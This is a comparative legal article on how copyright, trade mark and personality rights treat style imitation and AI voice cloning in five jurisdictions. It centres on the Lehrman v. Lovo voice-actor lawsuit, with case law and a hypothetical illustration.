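# Style, voice and likeness: how the law treats copies and learned imitations in the US, EU, Australia, China and Japan

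## The rights at issue, and one lawsuit that tested them

Copyright protects particular works, such as a novel, painting, song or recording. It mostly leaves people free to study those works and make new ones in the same style, which is how painters, writers and singers have always learned. Generative AI models, which are computer programs that produce text, images, music or speech after processing very many existing examples, now do something similar in seconds for anyone with a subscription. A learned imitation is a new work, voice or image that resembles earlier ones because its maker, human or model, learned their features, but that does not reproduce protected content. Whether the imitated person can object depends on which right they invoke and on what the developer or user did. Trade mark law and rights in a person's identity cover some imitations that copyright does not, under conditions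 that differ between the United States, the European Union, Australia, China and Japan.

One American lawsuit, *Lehrman v. Lovo*, put most of these rights before a single judge. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York. Lovo sold subscriptions to Genny, a program that reads scripts aloud in a voice the customer picks. Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, summarized the allegations in the actors' complaint. In October 2019 an anonymous user of Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, asked Sage to record what he called test scripts for radio ads. In May 2020 another anonymous user hired Lehrman to make recordings for research. Both actors asked in writing how the client would use the files, and delivered them only after the client promised to keep to the stated use. Sage earned $400 and Lehrman $1,200. Lovo was the client both times. A co-founder had written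 to Sage, and an employee had written to Lehrman.

In July 2023 the two heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling the voice as "Kyle Snow", and the actors say it was Genny's default voice. Sage found that Lovo was also selling a clone of her voice as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyer complained, Lovo replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings with permission, that hardly anyone had bought the two voices, and that it had taken them down. The actors say the voices stayed up.

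The actors sued in May 2024 on behalf of themselves and a proposed class of other voice actors and of Lovo's customers. Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. When deciding such a request, a US judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether the law offers a remedy for them. Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled on 10 July 2025. He therefore decided which claims the actors could pursue and made no finding about what Lovo did.

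The most straightforward claim was breach of contract, and it survived. Lovo argued that New York law requires a signed writing for an agreement that cannot be performed within a year, and that a few chat messages under screen names did not qualify. Oetken thought they plausibly did, because they described the recordings, the price and the limits on use, and the screen names could serve as signatures. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, saw in this a lesson about the risks of not contracting properly with people one does not employ. But a contract binds only its parties, so an actor whose voice a company had taken from a broadcast, without contacting the actor, would need some other right.

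### Copyright and the actual recording

Copyright gives the maker of an original work control over copying, adapting, distributing and publicly performing it. It protects expression, the particular form an author gives to ideas, but not the ideas themselves or the author's style. Style here means the features common to an author's works, such as palette, phrasing or manner, considered apart from any one work. To win in the United States, a claimant must prove that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the original's protected expression.

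A recorded reading can involve several rights at once. The script has its own copyright. The performer and the producer of the recording may also have related rights, which are separate from the script's copyright and protect the performance or the recording. American law instead treats a sound recording as a copyright work in its own right. Lehrman and Sage had registered their recordings with the US Copyright Office and based their copyright claims on those registrations.

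Sage's best and most traditional claim was that Lovo had used her real recording in its marketing without a licence, which raises no question about AI. Lovo had played part of the recording alongside the clone in a 2020 pitch to investors, and later posted the pitch on YouTube. Lovo pointed to Fiverr's terms of service, which give the buyer all rights in delivered work. But the next paragraph of those terms gives buyers of voice-overs only "basic rights" and requires an extra fee for promotional use, which Lovo conceded it had not paid. The claim was also within the three-year limit, which runs from when Sage discovered the use or should have. Oetken let the claim go ahead.

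### Training, the model and its output

The actors also claimed that Lovo had infringed their copyrights by training Genny on their recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim but allowed them to try again. They had repeatedly alleged that Lovo used their voices "to train Genny" but never explained, even roughly, what training is, so he could not tell which of a copyright owner's exclusive rights Lovo had allegedly infringed, or how.

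A generative model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, a developer first gathers examples and stores them on its computers as files. Software then feeds the examples through the model in pieces, has it predict something about each piece, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Lee (2025), in testimony to the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, quoted a judge's description of how language models are trained. The system removes a word from a passage, predicts it, adjusts according to whether it was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. The same judge remarked that no human reads a book this way. For images, a common method adds random noise to a picture and trains the model to remove it. A speech model typically learns to predict the sound that goes with a given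 text, and the developer's software compares the prediction with a real recording.

A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. When a user supplies a prompt, the model computes an output from the prompt and the parameters, either one word or short piece of sound at a time, or by removing noise in repeated passes. This process normally includes some randomness, so the same prompt can give different results. The model does not ordinarily look up a stored file and copy from it. A voice clone also needs information about a particular speaker. The developer can get this by training the model further on the speaker's recordings, or by using software to convert a short sample into a numerical description of the voice. According to the complaint, Genny's clones captured the pitch, timbre, cadence, breathiness and many other qualities of an actor's voice, and could speak words the actor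 had never said.

A court may have to judge three separate events in this process.

- **Copying for training.** The developer copies works in order to collect them and run them through the software. This can infringe even if nothing the model later produces resembles any of them, unless the developer has a licence or a defence. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Other systems have exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which allow copying for automated analysis on stated conditions.
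- **What the trained model holds.** Parameters are numbers, and most of them correspond to no particular work. Sometimes, however, a model retains enough of a training work for someone to reproduce the work from it, which is called memorisation. The model file may then count as a copy itself, and anyone who distributes it may be distributing the work.
- **The output.** Here the comparison is between what came out and a protected work, or between what came out and a recognisable person. How the developer trained the model matters less, though it may help to prove copying.

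Lehrman and Sage sued over both the model's training and its output. The copyright theories Oetken ruled on did not include a claim that the model itself was a copy of their recordings.

Oetken dismissed the output claim without leave to amend. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act allows people to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, so a sound-alike does not infringe the copyright in the recording it imitates. The actors did not allege that Genny had ever reproduced their original recordings, or even that it could. In a television comparison that Oetken cited, Sage and "Sally Coleman" sounded alike but said different words. He concluded that the actors were in effect asking for copyright in their voices as such, and that a voice is too abstract for copyright to cover. He left open whether a clone would infringe if it generated a perfect copy of a protected recording,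 with the same words and the same sound. The claim that Lovo had contributed to infringement by its customers also failed, because no customer had reproduced the recordings either.

The quality of the imitation therefore made no difference to the actors' copyright claim over the output. Lovo's advertising of voices "cloned to near perfection" did not help that claim, although it later helped the actors under New York law.

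### Trade marks

A trade mark is a sign, such as a name or logo, that shows buyers whose goods or services they are getting. Its owner can stop others from using a sign in ways likely to confuse buyers about who is supplying them. In the United States, the federal Lanham Act also covers unregistered signs and false suggestions that someone endorses a product, so celebrities can sue under it when advertisers use their faces without permission.

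Oetken saw no reason to protect images but exclude voices altogether, and he rejected Lovo's point that Lehrman and Sage were not celebrities. The actors' argument still failed because of how their voices are used. A celebrity's face in an advertisement suggests that the celebrity endorses the product, whereas a voice actor's voice is the product itself. Clients pay for its tone and delivery, and then own the recording. Oetken drew a comparison with an older case, which Babe Ruth's daughters lost, over a calendar containing photographs of the baseball player. Everyone recognised Ruth, but the pictures showed what was in the calendar rather than who had published it.

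Oetken also considered a new voice actor who happens to sound very like Sage. Because the Lanham Act does not require intent, he found it hard to see why, on the actors' theory, Sage could not sue the newcomer. That is a good argument, and it applies to human imitators and coincidental resemblances as much as to software. But the ruling does not establish that voices can never be trade marks. The actors had not pleaded that the public treats their voices as a badge of origin, and Oetken admitted in a footnote that Lovo had barely developed the point he decided on. A voice that a company has used for years to identify itself would present a different case.

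The actors' other Lanham Act claim, for false advertising, also failed. Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones. It had promised customers full commercial rights in them, but this part of the Act covers only false statements about a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin," which do not include statements about licensing.

### Rights in identity

Rights in identity protect a person, whereas copyright protects a work and trade mark law protects a sign used in the market. In the United States the usual form is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, likeness, voice or other signs of identity. Civil-law countries have personality rights, which protect a person's image, voice, name and dignity whether or not these have commercial value. New York has a privacy statute that works much like a right of publicity. Sections 50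 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law let a living person sue over the use of their name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice in the state for advertising or trade without their written consent.

This was the actors' strongest ground against the clones themselves. Lovo's main defence was that New York's legislature must have meant to leave replicas of living people unprotected, because the provision it added in 2021 covered only digital replicas of the dead. A digital replica is a realistic, computer-generated representation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under the old sections, so the legislature had no need to mention the living again. If "picture" covers an avatar, he saw no principled reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He also quoted *Midler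 v. Ford*, the 1988 sound-alike case, on how closely a voice is tied to identity.

Lovo's use of invented names did not defeat the actors' claim either. New York courts regularly reject suits over fictional characters who merely share some traits with a real person, and Lovo might have argued that "Kyle Snow" was such a character. Oetken reasoned that the statute protects the voice itself, and that the actors had plausibly alleged copying of the whole voice. He distinguished this from copying only "certain attributes" of a voice, like tone or pitch. That distinction is probably the most useful part of the opinion on learned imitation in general. Under it, a synthetic voice blended from thousands of speakers, and recognisable as none of them, would give no single speaker a claim, however much the model had learned from each.

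Whether the claim was filed in time was a closer question. The statute allows one year from first publication, and Lovo had published the voices well before that. But a new publication starts a new one-year period, and Genny kept producing new clips. Oetken thought this was enough to let the claim proceed for now. Lovo also suggested that federal copyright law displaces the New York statute. That is a large question, but Lovo hardly argued it, and Oetken rejected the suggestion in a footnote on the ground that the statute protects a person's identity.

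The actors could also sue under New York's consumer protection law. Lovo had told subscribers that they could use its voices commercially. Oetken said this was correct under federal copyright and trade mark law, but it was wrong under New York's Civil Rights Law, and customers who used the clones could be liable themselves. They had therefore received something worth less than Lovo had promised, and the actors could sue as competitors who had lost business through the false promise. This claim depends on the identity right, because the promise would have been true if the clones had been lawful in New York.

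The court dismissed the remaining claims. The fraud claim repeated the breach-of-contract claim and lacked the right kind of financial loss. The Civil Rights Law displaced the claims for unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition.

### What became of the case

The actors took up the invitation to explain training in a second amended complaint dated 31 July 2025, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a running record of the case on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo moved to dismiss the new training claim in September. The actors defended it in October in a brief, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025), with sections on Lovo's cloning technology and training process. In its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo still called the claim "conclusory, speculative, and factually unmoored". Oetken extended the deadlines for gathering evidence and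 set a hearing on the motion for 16 June 2026.

The hearing did not take place on that date. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) says the company filed on 27 May for Chapter 7, the American procedure for liquidation, which automatically halts lawsuits against the debtor. Oetken stayed the case the next day, leaving the training claim undecided. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, a small sum to divide among a class of voice actors. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the suit at the end of August.

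Other courts may reach the training question first. *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who say their voices were used to develop AI systems. Oetken's opinion does not bind those judges, since it comes from a trial court. It is also a ruling on the pleadings, and the surviving claims over the voice clones rest on one state's law.

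### Five legal systems

That dependence on one state is typical of the United States, where Congress legislates on copyright and most of trade mark law, while the states govern contracts and publicity rights, so protection for a voice can differ from state to state. The European Union has harmonised trade marks and much of copyright and related rights, and its Court of Justice interprets the common rules. Personality rights remain national, so a French claimant and a German one rely on different law. Australia combines statutes on copyright, trade marks and consumer protection with judge-made law, especially passing off, a claim against someone who misrepresents goods or services as another's or as endorsed by another. It has no general right of publicity. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a book on personality rights and extends protection to the voice, and separate statutes cover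 copyright, trade marks and unfair competition. Japan also has separate statutes for those three subjects, but its courts developed the right of publicity from personality rights and the Civil Code's general provision on wrongful harm. The United States and Australia protect sound recordings by copyright, while the EU, China and Japan give record producers related rights.

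## Style and expression in copyright

Oetken thought a voice was too abstract for copyright to protect, and the same objection could be made to protecting an artist's style. Under international law, copyright protects expression and not ideas. Rosati, in *The future of the movie industry in the wake of generative AI*, cites the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the WIPO Copyright Treaty for this rule. The United States, the EU, Australia, China and Japan have joined both.

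Neither treaty mentions style, nor does section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act, which denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". American courts therefore have to decide whether a manner of drawing is more like a method or more like the drawing itself. The Supreme Court addressed a related question in 1879 in *Baker v. Selden*, a dispute over a book that explained a bookkeeping system. The Court held that copyright covered the book, and that only a patent could have covered the system. It added that the author of a treatise on perspective could not use copyright to stop others drawing in perspective, even if nobody had done so before. But the Court treated pictures made to please the eye differently, because their purpose lies in their form.

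In *Copyrighting Style*, Buccafusco (2025) found that American courts have split about evenly between treating style as expression and treating it as an idea or technique, though he admits that it is hard to say how many trial court opinions equal one from the Supreme Court. He thinks both camps are right. A painter's line and a poet's diction are part of how they express things, but he argues that the same choices, described more generally, are techniques like Cubism or Impressionism, which nobody should own.

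### Reasons for leaving style free

The most common reason for not protecting style is that doing so would restrict what other people can create. Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* gives the example of grunge, whose bands shared heavy guitars, intense vocals and a mixture of punk and metal. Copyright protects "Smells Like Teen Spirit" and "Even Flow" as songs. If it had also protected their shared sound, Nirvana or Pearl Jam might have been able to stop Silverchair from recording. Similarly, people often mistake the American series *Avatar: The Last Airbender* for Japanese anime because it looks so similar, but it copies no particular show.

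Artists also draw heavily on earlier styles. Buccafusco imagines a young painter, Leo, who spends many hours studying how an older painter, Frida, renders shadows and trees, and then paints his home town that way. Frida presumably learned from somebody too, so a right over her style would let her control what she had taken freely from others.

Style is also vague. A judge can compare two pictures side by side, but it would be hard to say which features of an illustrator's work make up her style, how many of them a newcomer may use, or whether her early work counts. Creative Commons points to the superhero artist Jack Kirby, whose influence on other artists was so large that much later work evokes his. Buccafusco also objects that copyright attaches to works, while a right in style would in effect attach to a whole career, and that such a right would favour famous artists, because judges recognise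 their styles and not those of obscure artists.

*Baker v. Selden* suggests a further reason. An inventor who wants to control a method must show the patent office that it is new, and the patent expires after about twenty years. Copyright requires no examination and lasts for decades after the author's death. If it covered methods of painting, painters would get a longer monopoly than inventors, without having to show that their methods were new.

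Imitation can still hurt artists, who may have spent decades developing a style that a stranger can now request by name, and some artists want a right in style for that reason. But the points above explain why courts look for more than a shared style before they find infringement.

### Levels of abstraction

Learned Hand, a judge on the federal appeals court in New York, gave the best-known account of where ideas end and expression begins. Anne Nichols wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit play in which a Jewish son and an Irish Catholic daughter marry secretly and their fathers rage at each other until grandchildren reconcile them. Universal later made *The Cohens and The Kellys*, a film about Jewish and Irish families whose children marry secretly.

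Copyright must cover more than a work's exact words, Hand explained in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), because a plagiarist could otherwise escape by making trivial changes. But a play can be described at increasingly general levels: its dialogue; the sequence of scenes, with each character's motives; a bare outline of a quarrel, a marriage, a birth and a reconciliation; and finally, perhaps, only its title. Protection ends at some level of generality, though Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

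Hand found the case itself easy. The fathers in the play fight over religion, which does not appear in the film. What the two works had in common was "no more susceptible of copyright than the outline of Romeo and Juliet". Hand also dismissed a chart Nichols had offered as proof, which matched the characters of both works because each felt "love", "anger" or "anxiety". Words that general fit almost any father in any comedy. The words people use for style in a prompt are just as general, so two pictures can both be "whimsical" or "epic" without having a single line in common.

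American courts apply Hand's idea through the test of substantial similarity, but not all in the same way. In New York, courts traditionally ask whether an ordinary observer would recognise the later work as taken from the earlier one. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, they imagine a "more discerning" observer who sets the unprotected parts aside and compares the rest. In California and the other western states, a claimant must show that the two works are alike both in their objective features (the "extrinsic" test) and in the subjective impression they make on an ordinary person (the "intrinsic" test).

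Similarity in style is most likely to affect the outcome under the intrinsic test, because the jury relies on its general impression. Creative Commons discusses *Williams v. Gaye*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's verdict that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" had copied Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The dissenting judge objected that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that the majority had let Gaye's family own a musical style. The majority denied giving the family ownership of a style and called the accusation hyperbole. Debevoise's *Copyright’s Big Year* (2026) reports that the same court upheld a verdict for the tattoo artist Kat Von D in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, but that judges in separate opinions sharply questioned the intrinsic test and suggested that a larger panel might reconsider it.

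### A film poster, a mural and a romance

*Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* is the case people cite most often for the view that copyright can protect style. In 1976 *The New Yorker* published a cover by Saul Steinberg that showed the world as a parochial New Yorker sees it. A few detailed blocks of Manhattan fill the lower half. Beyond the Hudson, the rest of the United States is a small patch with a handful of names on it, and across the Pacific are three flat shapes labelled China, Japan and Russia. Columbia later advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster showing the view east, across Manhattan and the Atlantic to a cluster of Russian buildings. Columbia's art director had bought a poster of Steinberg's cover and hung it in his office, and he told the artist he hired to use it to make the film poster look more recognisably like New York.

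Stanton (1987), in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries*, ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'", and he counted the sketchy, whimsical drawing and the spiky, childlike lettering against Columbia. But most of his comparison concerns specific details. Both pictures show the view straight down a wide two-way cross street, although most cross streets in New York are one-way. The water towers, the cars and the red sign above a parking lot in one picture could be mistaken for those in the other. Columbia's artist also reproduced the mistakes in Steinberg's shadows. Steinberg had invented his buildings, so Columbia could not answer that both artists had drawn the same street.

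Stanton accepted that anyone could use the idea of a map drawn from a self-centred point of view. If Columbia had borrowed that idea and the whimsical linework but drawn its own streets, it would probably have won. Under the decision, a shared style can strengthen a case built on shared details. Stanton did not say that style alone would be enough, though people sometimes read the decision that way.

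The same court has ruled against artists who rely on style alone. The artist Maya Hayuk declined a request from Starbucks to make material for an advertising campaign, and said the company then took the "core" of her art. According to Steptoe's *Judge Swain Rejects Artist’s Copyright Claim Against Starbucks Over Ad Campaign*, Hayuk admitted the advertisements were not carbon copies, and the judge found no precedent for protecting the core of a set of works.

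Novelists face the same difficulty with genre. Bricker Graydon's *Copyright Infringement and Substantial Similarity* describes a suit by an aspiring author who claimed that an established writer's *Crave* novels copied from six registered drafts of her unpublished young adult paranormal romance. The judge rejected the claim in March 2026 because the works were similar "only in the ways that all young adult romantasy fiction novels are similar" (judgment on Docket Alarm).

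### ChatGPT's summaries and Hachette's covers

Courts applied the same test in two recent cases that involved, or may have involved, AI. In the first, authors suing OpenAI said some of ChatGPT's answers infringed the copyright in their books, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that part of the claim. Judge Sidney Stein refused on 27 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about books by George R.R. Martin, who wrote *A Game of Thrones*.

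One output was a detailed summary of that novel. Stein thought it conveyed the book's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward*. He took the same view of ChatGPT's outlines for possible sequels. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that he applied the more discerning observer test but said the ordinary observer test would have led to the same result. He did not think it mattered that the summary left out many plot twists, because it still condensed setting, plot and characters that copyright protects.

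The summary retold Martin's story in a chatbot's prose and had little to do with his manner of writing. Someone who wrote a new story with new characters in sentences that sounded just like Martin's would be much safer under *Nichols*, even though readers might notice that resemblance sooner. Summaries of news are also safer. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming* explains that Stein distinguished them because anyone may use facts, whereas a novelist invents the events a summary repeats.

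The ruling raises the awkward question of whether reviewers, study-guide writers and others who summarise novels might infringe copyright too. The answer depends partly on the level of detail. A sentence about noble families fighting over a throne is high on Hand's ladder, while an account of who betrays whom, in order, is much lower. The answer also depends on fair use, on which Stein expressly gave no view. He had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find the works substantially similar.

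The second case has come to nothing so far. Robert Santora, a freelance artist who had made covers for ten novels by the thriller writer Sandra Brown, sued when her publisher, Hachette, brought out new covers. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) found only one mention of AI in the original complaint, as an example of how Hachette might have made the new covers. Most coverage, including Weld's *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (2025), nevertheless presented it as a suit about AI. Hachette said its in-house designers had made the covers.

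Santora's complaint was about Brown's name in large sans-serif letters and a "streamlined look and feel". Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* predicted that the claim would struggle because nobody owns large lettering or a modern look, but said he might succeed if he could show that Hachette had copied a particular combination of layout, colour and type. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the judge dismissed the claims in July 2026 because Santora had not yet shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. The dismissal therefore did not depend on whether a person or a program had made the covers.

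### Creative choices in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice bases copyright protection on the author's creative choices. *Infopaq* (2009) concerned a Danish company that scanned newspapers for its clients and printed each search term with the five words on either side. The Court held that copying even eleven words could infringe copyright if they expressed the journalist's own intellectual creation. Copyright doesn't protect individual words, but a writer can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them.

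*Cofemel* (2019) applied this standard to jeans and T-shirts. A garment counts as a work if it reflects its designer's personality through free and creative choices. A pleasing visual effect is not enough, because beauty is subjective. A work must also be identifiable with sufficient precision and objectivity, a condition the Court set in *Levola Hengelo* (2018), when it refused copyright in the taste of a cheese spread.

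That left national judges unsure how to compare two objects. The Court answered on 4 December 2025 in *Mio and konektra*, where a Swedish maker of dining tables and a Swiss maker of modular metal furniture had each accused a competitor of copying. The Court said a judge must identify the creative elements of the earlier work and decide whether the later object recognisably reproduces them. Whether the two objects make the same overall impression is a test for registered designs and does not matter here. DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content infringe pre-existing copyright works?* (2026) considers the ruling perfectly applicable to AI outputs.

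The Court also held that a highly original work gets no wider protection than a modestly original one. Rosati had written a few months earlier that the degree of originality does affect the scope of protection. The two views may differ little in practice, since a plain table contains few creative choices for a rival to copy.

*Mio and konektra* seems to favour learned imitation. People who call an image "pure" Steinberg are usually reporting an overall impression, which no longer counts in the EU. Rosati nevertheless sees no reason to rule out liability for imitating a style. She argues that EU law would not need an exception for pastiche if imitating a style could never infringe. She also cites Advocate General Emiliou, an adviser to the Court, who thought that borrowed elements might be "stylistic" and still original, especially in combination.

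Rosati has a point, but it is narrower than it first seems. Emiliou was writing about someone who closely imitates the style of a single work, and Rosati requires that the style be original and precise enough to count as a work. A combination of features in one picture may well meet that test, but a manner spread over twenty years of pictures seems hardly easier to define precisely than the taste of a cheese. Much of the disagreement is about the word "style". An American judge would probably use "expression" for what Rosati would protect as the style of a work.

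### "Substantial part" in Australia

In Australia, a person infringes copyright by reproducing all or a substantial part of a work, and judges consider the quality of the part taken more than its quantity. In the leading case, *IceTV v Nine Network* (2009), IceTV compiled television listings by predicting the coming week's programmes from those of earlier weeks, then correcting its predictions against published guides. The broadcaster Nine claimed that this copied the times and titles in its schedules.

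The High Court of Australia found for IceTV. Nine had put a lot of skill and money into deciding what to show and when, but there was hardly any choice about how to write down that a certain programme starts at half past eight. The judges counted only the originality in the expression, and the parts IceTV took had almost none. An artist who has spent years developing a style has a similar problem, because a court will count that effort only where it shows in the particular picture.

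*Elwood Clothing v Cotton On* (2008) went further in the claimant's favour. Elwood sold a T-shirt printed with words and numbers in a sporty, vintage-looking arrangement. Cotton On used it as a starting point for its own shirts, which had different words and numbers. The trial judge thought Cotton On had taken only ideas, but the Full Federal Court disagreed on appeal. The court reasoned that nobody was meant to read the shirt for information, so the artistic work was its layout, balance and the way its parts related to each other, which Cotton On had reproduced.

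Elwood could point to one arrangement on one shirt and show where each part of it appeared on Cotton On's. This distinguishes the case from Santora's claim to the "look and feel" of his covers, although *Elwood* is easy to read as protecting the same thing. Santora's large letters and streamlined look were closer to a description that many covers would fit. The *Elwood* judges did set the threshold for copying lower than some others might have. Under their decision, a designer can copy a shirt even if she replaces every word and number on it.

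### Directly perceptible features in Japan

Japan's Supreme Court set its test for adaptation in 2001, in a case named after *Esashi Oiwake*, a folk song from the Hokkaido port of Esashi. An author had opened a book by describing Esashi as a town that was once rich from herring and was now quiet, but came back to life each September for a festival of the song. A documentary by the broadcaster NHK began with narration that made the same points in much the same order. Two lower courts found that NHK had adapted the book without permission.

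Japan's Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. It held that a later work is an adaptation only if people who encounter it can directly perceive the essential features of the earlier work's expression. It is not enough for the two works to share ideas, feelings, facts or events, or wording that anyone might use. The author's view that the September festival was the high point of the year in Esashi was unusual, perhaps his alone, because people there generally thought that of a shrine festival in August. The Court still treated his view as an idea, so proving that an idea was original does not help a claimant in Japan.

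Copying a picture's arrangement can meet the test. In the same month, the Tokyo High Court ruled for a photographer who had carefully arranged watermelons for a picture, and against another who had photographed different watermelons in a similar arrangement. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs took the orthodox position on style itself in its 2024 guidance on AI and copyright, treating a shared style as a shared idea.

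### Themes and plots in China

China's Copyright Law has no clause like section 102(b), but its courts apply the distinction between ideas and expression as a general principle. In the leading case, the Taiwanese novelist and television writer Qiong Yao said that another television writer, Yu Zheng, had taken the plot of her *Plum Blossom Scar* for his 2014 series *Palace 3: The Lost Daughter*. A Beijing court agreed with her that year and awarded 5 million yuan, and the city's High Court upheld the ruling in 2015.

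The reasoning is close to Hand's. The judges compared a story to a pyramid, with its theme at the tip and its most concrete details at the base. A theme or a bare relationship between characters is an idea. A plot becomes expression when the author has worked it out in enough detail, with particular characters and particular events that follow from one another. The Beijing courts found that Yu had copied at that level of detail.

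The Supreme People's Court addressed what copyright does not protect in a dispute over two television dramas about army cavalry units, which it made a guiding case for lower courts in 2017. Both dramas drew on the same period of history, and the Court held that anyone may use a shared subject and setting and the events that naturally go with them. Neither case concerned the look of a picture. Chinese courts have found that AI images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman infringed copyright, but as DLA Piper observes, an output containing a recognisable character is different from one that merely reflects somebody's style.

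### One picture and four outputs

A hypothetical example shows how these tests compare. An illustrator paints a flooded city street at dusk, seen from a rooftop. In the middle, a girl in a yellow raincoat rows a bathtub towards the viewer. Washing lines cross above her, a heron stands on a half-sunk tram to the left, and a zigzag of lit windows is reflected in the water. The colours are teal and ochre. The illustrator always outlines her figures in thin red and gives them long necks and tiny hands. A user produces four images with an image model trained on the picture. Nobody disputes the copying and no exception applies, so the only question is whether the user took enough of the picture's expression to infringe.

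**The first output**, a mountain village in teal and ochre, does not infringe copyright in any of the five jurisdictions. A painter's pair of colours is roughly equivalent to a journalist's single words, which copyright does not protect on their own under *Infopaq*.

**The second output** has the illustrator's whole style, including her palette, her red outline and her way of drawing necks and hands, but it shows a football match. Most readers would recognise the style as hers at once. The case resembles Buccafusco's example of Leo, who painted a town that Frida had never seen. Buccafusco thinks Leo should win, because a copyist should be liable only for taking both the form of a work and the subject to which the author applied it. *Steinberg* also points towards no infringement, because the pictures have no details in common for the shared style to reinforce. The result should be the same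 in China, in Australia, because the output lacks the kind of shared arrangement that decided *Elwood*, and in Japan, where the cultural agency's guidance fits the case almost exactly. The EU is a little less certain. The illustrator could follow Rosati and argue that the red outlines and odd proportions are a recognisable combination of creative choices from her picture. The defendant would answer that they are habits found in all her pictures, and that the creative choices in this one lie mainly in the scene.

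**The third output** uses the illustrator's idea as well as the style. It shows a boy paddling a wardrobe through a drowned city, but the view is along the water instead of down from a roof, the streets and buildings are different, and there is no heron, tram or washing.

This is the hardest of the four. The idea of a child afloat on household furniture may be entirely hers, but under *Esashi Oiwake* that is irrelevant in Japan, where this output looks safest. To find infringement, an EU judge would have to identify a creative element of the original that is still recognisable in the output, and there are few candidates. An Australian judge would find it hard to identify a substantial part, and a Chinese judge would probably place a child, a flood and a floating wardrobe near the tip of the pyramid, among the unprotected ideas. The user should also win in the United States on the reasoning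 in *Nichols*. But the output now matches the original in both subject and manner, and an American jury that goes by general impression might be more likely than a judge to find infringement.

**The fourth output** keeps the composition but changes the things in it. The view is from the same rooftop, down the same street. A boy in a green coat rows a wooden crate where the girl rowed her bathtub. A pelican replaces the heron and a bus replaces the tram, both in the same positions. The washing lines and the zigzag of windows have not moved.

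The user would probably lose in all five systems. In the US, the facts resemble those of *Steinberg*, and changing some parts of the picture is no defence to copying the rest. In Australia, the swapped animals and vehicles correspond to Cotton On's new words and numbers. A Japanese court could find that viewers still directly perceive the original's essential features, as they could with the watermelons, and a Chinese court would be considering a specific arrangement rather than a theme. In the EU, recolouring everything in pink and grey to make the picture feel quite different would not help, because the overall impression helps neither the defendant nor the illustrator, and the viewpoint and the placing of the figures would still be recognisable.

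If the user kept asking for new versions, changing the viewpoint a little each time and then the buildings, the fourth output would gradually turn into the third. At some point, the new versions would stop infringing. Hand's remark about the boundary applies to pictures as much as to plays.

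## Independent creation and proof of copying

The flooded-street example assumed copying. If an artist had painted the fourth output without ever encountering the illustrator's picture, directly or through a model, it would not infringe copyright in any of the five systems, however closely the two pictures matched. Copyright does not prevent independent creation, which means making a similar work without drawing on the earlier one, whereas a patent can stop someone who arrives at the same invention alone. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1936), Learned Hand thought that a man who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and by some magic wrote the same poem would be an author, with a copyright of his own.

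A writer is unlikely to reproduce a Keats poem by chance, but two songwriters can more easily arrive at similar tunes because popular songs are short and composers choose from a small stock of notes and chords. Much of the law on independent creation therefore comes from disputes between songwriters.

Claimants rarely have a witness to the copying, so American courts let them prove it indirectly. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) gives the two elements of this proof as access and substantial similarity. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the earlier work, and the owner may have created that opportunity by putting the work online. Similarity is evidence that the defendant copied, and courts also use it to decide whether the defendant took too much. If the resemblance is striking enough to make coincidence implausible, a claimant may not need separate proof of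 access.

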